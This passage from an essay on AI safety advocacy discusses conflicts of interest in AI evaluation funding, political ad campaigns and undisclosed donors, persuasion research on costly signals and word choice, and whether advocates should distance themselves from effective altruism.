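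Bak-Coleman (2026) raises a broader objection in his earlier article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He asks readers to imagine oil investors funding a charity that funds the people who inspect oil companies, and argues that this arrangement would damage trust even if everyone in it were honest. A wider choice of evaluators would help, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio alongside METR. But evaluators from outside the movement can have conflicts too. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude.

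An experiment shows why disclosing financial incentives may not be enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested values to them. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and $24 when it was disclosed. The estimators discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. An evaluator therefore gains more credibility by refusing a payment than by accepting and disclosing it.

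### Republican messengers and other allies

Public First Action, the nonprofit that Anthropic helps fund, tried having Republican politicians deliver the message. Republican viewers who distrust effective altruists might listen to them. In July 2026 the group announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI safeguards. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*, the project began with more than $7 million of advertising featuring Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody.

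Research on climate change gives this idea some support. *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change Through Targeted Advertising* (Goldberg et al., 2021) tested a month of online video advertisements in two competitive congressional districts. The videos used speakers likely to appeal to conservatives, including a former Republican congressman. In surveys of 1,600 people, the campaign raised Republicans' acceptance of the existence, causes and harms of climate change by several percentage points. The study measured opinions soon after the advertisements ran and did not measure how people voted.

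Public First Action's results are harder to judge. Leading the Future also paid for advertisements on Donalds's behalf, so his election doesn't show which message worked. Other groups that want regulation may undo some of the project's work by leading Republican senators to conclude that AI safety money is Democratic money after all. Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together was spending $2.5 million against Senators Jon Husted and Roger Marshall.

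Public First Action has also been less open than it asks AI companies to be. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million from donors the group would not name had passed through it to election groups. The article contrasted this with Leading the Future, whose election arm disclosed its donors, although it too funded a nonprofit that did not. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 openly, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard." That may be true, but it is riskier for a group whose opponents already accuse it of secret funding. In a comment on the article, another critic objected that the network was supporting Trump-aligned conservatives who had no real commitment to AI safety.

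Safety advocates have also found allies outside party politics. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 in 2024. The child-safety group Common Sense Media, like Encode, opposed the federal ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. That October the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The signatories included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

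These people are too varied to be plausibly called a single sect, but their priorities also differ. Actors who want control over copies of their voices might accept a bill that doesn't address loss of control over AI. A coalition can also look fake if it hides its origins. Irreplaceable, a campaign that veterans of climate groups launched in August 2026, planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges and offered organisers $2,000 a week. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the campaign named no donors and that one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety. The students may be sincere, but without a donor list, a sceptic could easily call the campaign astroturfing, a paid effort posing as a grassroots one.

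### Exposing the critics' money

Some advocates and sympathetic watchdogs responded to the attacks by investigating the attackers, as Johnston did when he traced posts on X to accounts with industry ties. The progressive group Demand Progress built a website that tracks Leading the Future's spending. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker* reports that the site covered 21 races and showed the $5.7 million that Leading the Future had by then spent against Alex Bores. Voters can use this information, particularly when an advertisement about a candidate's character doesn't mention that AI investors paid for it.

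Pointing to opponents' funding also exposes safety advocates to the same scrutiny. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz's founders and others as one small group of donors that gave over $180 million before the midterms. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) presents the campaign as a contest between a network linked to OpenAI and one linked to Anthropic. Readers who learn that both sides depend on AI money may reasonably trust neither. Exposing a donor also doesn't answer an argument, and advocates who dismiss Andreessen Horowitz's objections because of its investments have little basis for complaining when critics dismiss METR because of its donors.

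### Statements and acts that cost the speaker something

People who argue against their own interests are harder to dismiss. In 1966 Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had students read arguments about the justice system that supposedly came from a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal had little influence when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but he was persuasive when he argued that they should have more.

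Actions can have a similar effect. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd et al., 2018) studied volunteers who promoted a solar panel scheme in 58 Connecticut towns. Those who had installed panels through the scheme recruited 62.8% more households than those who had not. The volunteers with panels may also have been keener or better organised, but online experiments with 1,805 people supported the idea that people saw installing panels as a sign of sincere belief.

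Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo both risked money to speak freely about AI. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. Their pledge is generous but only loosely connected to what they say about AI, and critics can present it as another tie to effective altruism. Anthropic would come closer to the solar volunteers' example if it slowed down before its competitors, because it would be doing what it asks of others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with good decisions made "at substantial cost" but finds other decisions deeply disappointing, so observers can cite whichever ones fit their opinion of it.

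### Replacing the word "safety"

Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI Safety Institute, and the United States replaced it with "standards" in the name of its own. Advocates often use similar words. One of the nonprofits behind *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, is called Guidelight AI Standards. Changing a word can affect opinion. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011), Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was real. Among Republicans, 44% said yes when it was called "global warming" and 60% said yes when it was called "climate change," while Democrats answered almost identically for both terms.

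The new words also have drawbacks. "Security" suggests protection against hackers and foreign governments, not against a company's own model behaving in ways nobody intended. An institute that adopts a narrower name may drop work that no longer fits. And a new name may not satisfy opponents, as MRC Free Speech America's complaint about rebranding showed.

### Whether to defend effective altruism or leave it behind

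People who care about AI safety disagree about whether to defend effective altruism, the movement that helped build the field. William MacAskill argued in *Effective Altruism in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the movement should help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence rather than fade away or retreat to its older causes. Robinson and Peter Singer have defended the movement in public, while Anthropic's leaders have moved away from it.

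The argument for leaving effective altruism is that the case for AI safety no longer needs it. Anyone can read about the break-in at Hugging Face and want better safeguards without accepting a theory about the welfare of distant strangers or shrimp. Many researchers never joined the movement, and they gain nothing by explaining its philosophy in a 20-minute meeting with a senator. Since very few Americans know what effective altruism is, defending it publicly may also introduce it to them as a controversy. Tallinn gave a different reason for separation in 2023, when he warned against relying on effective altruists' good intentions to govern AI companies. Binding rules would apply to executives regardless of their beliefs.

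Those who want to defend effective altruism reply that its role in AI safety is publicly documented. Its donors still fund much of the field, so people who drop the name but keep the money seem to confirm that they had something to hide. Defenders also argue that leaving the movement abandons those who stay, including people who joined to pay for malaria nets. And leaving may not end the attacks, because opponents can switch from "effective altruist" to "doomer".

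Much of this disagreement disappears if each person describes their own history. Researchers who never belonged to the movement can say so, and those who did can acknowledge it and return to the evidence. Organisations can publish their grants without defending a whole philosophy. This is harder for people such as Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead the movement before he joined Anthropic. He can't convincingly distance himself from it, and whatever he says about it will reflect on his employer.
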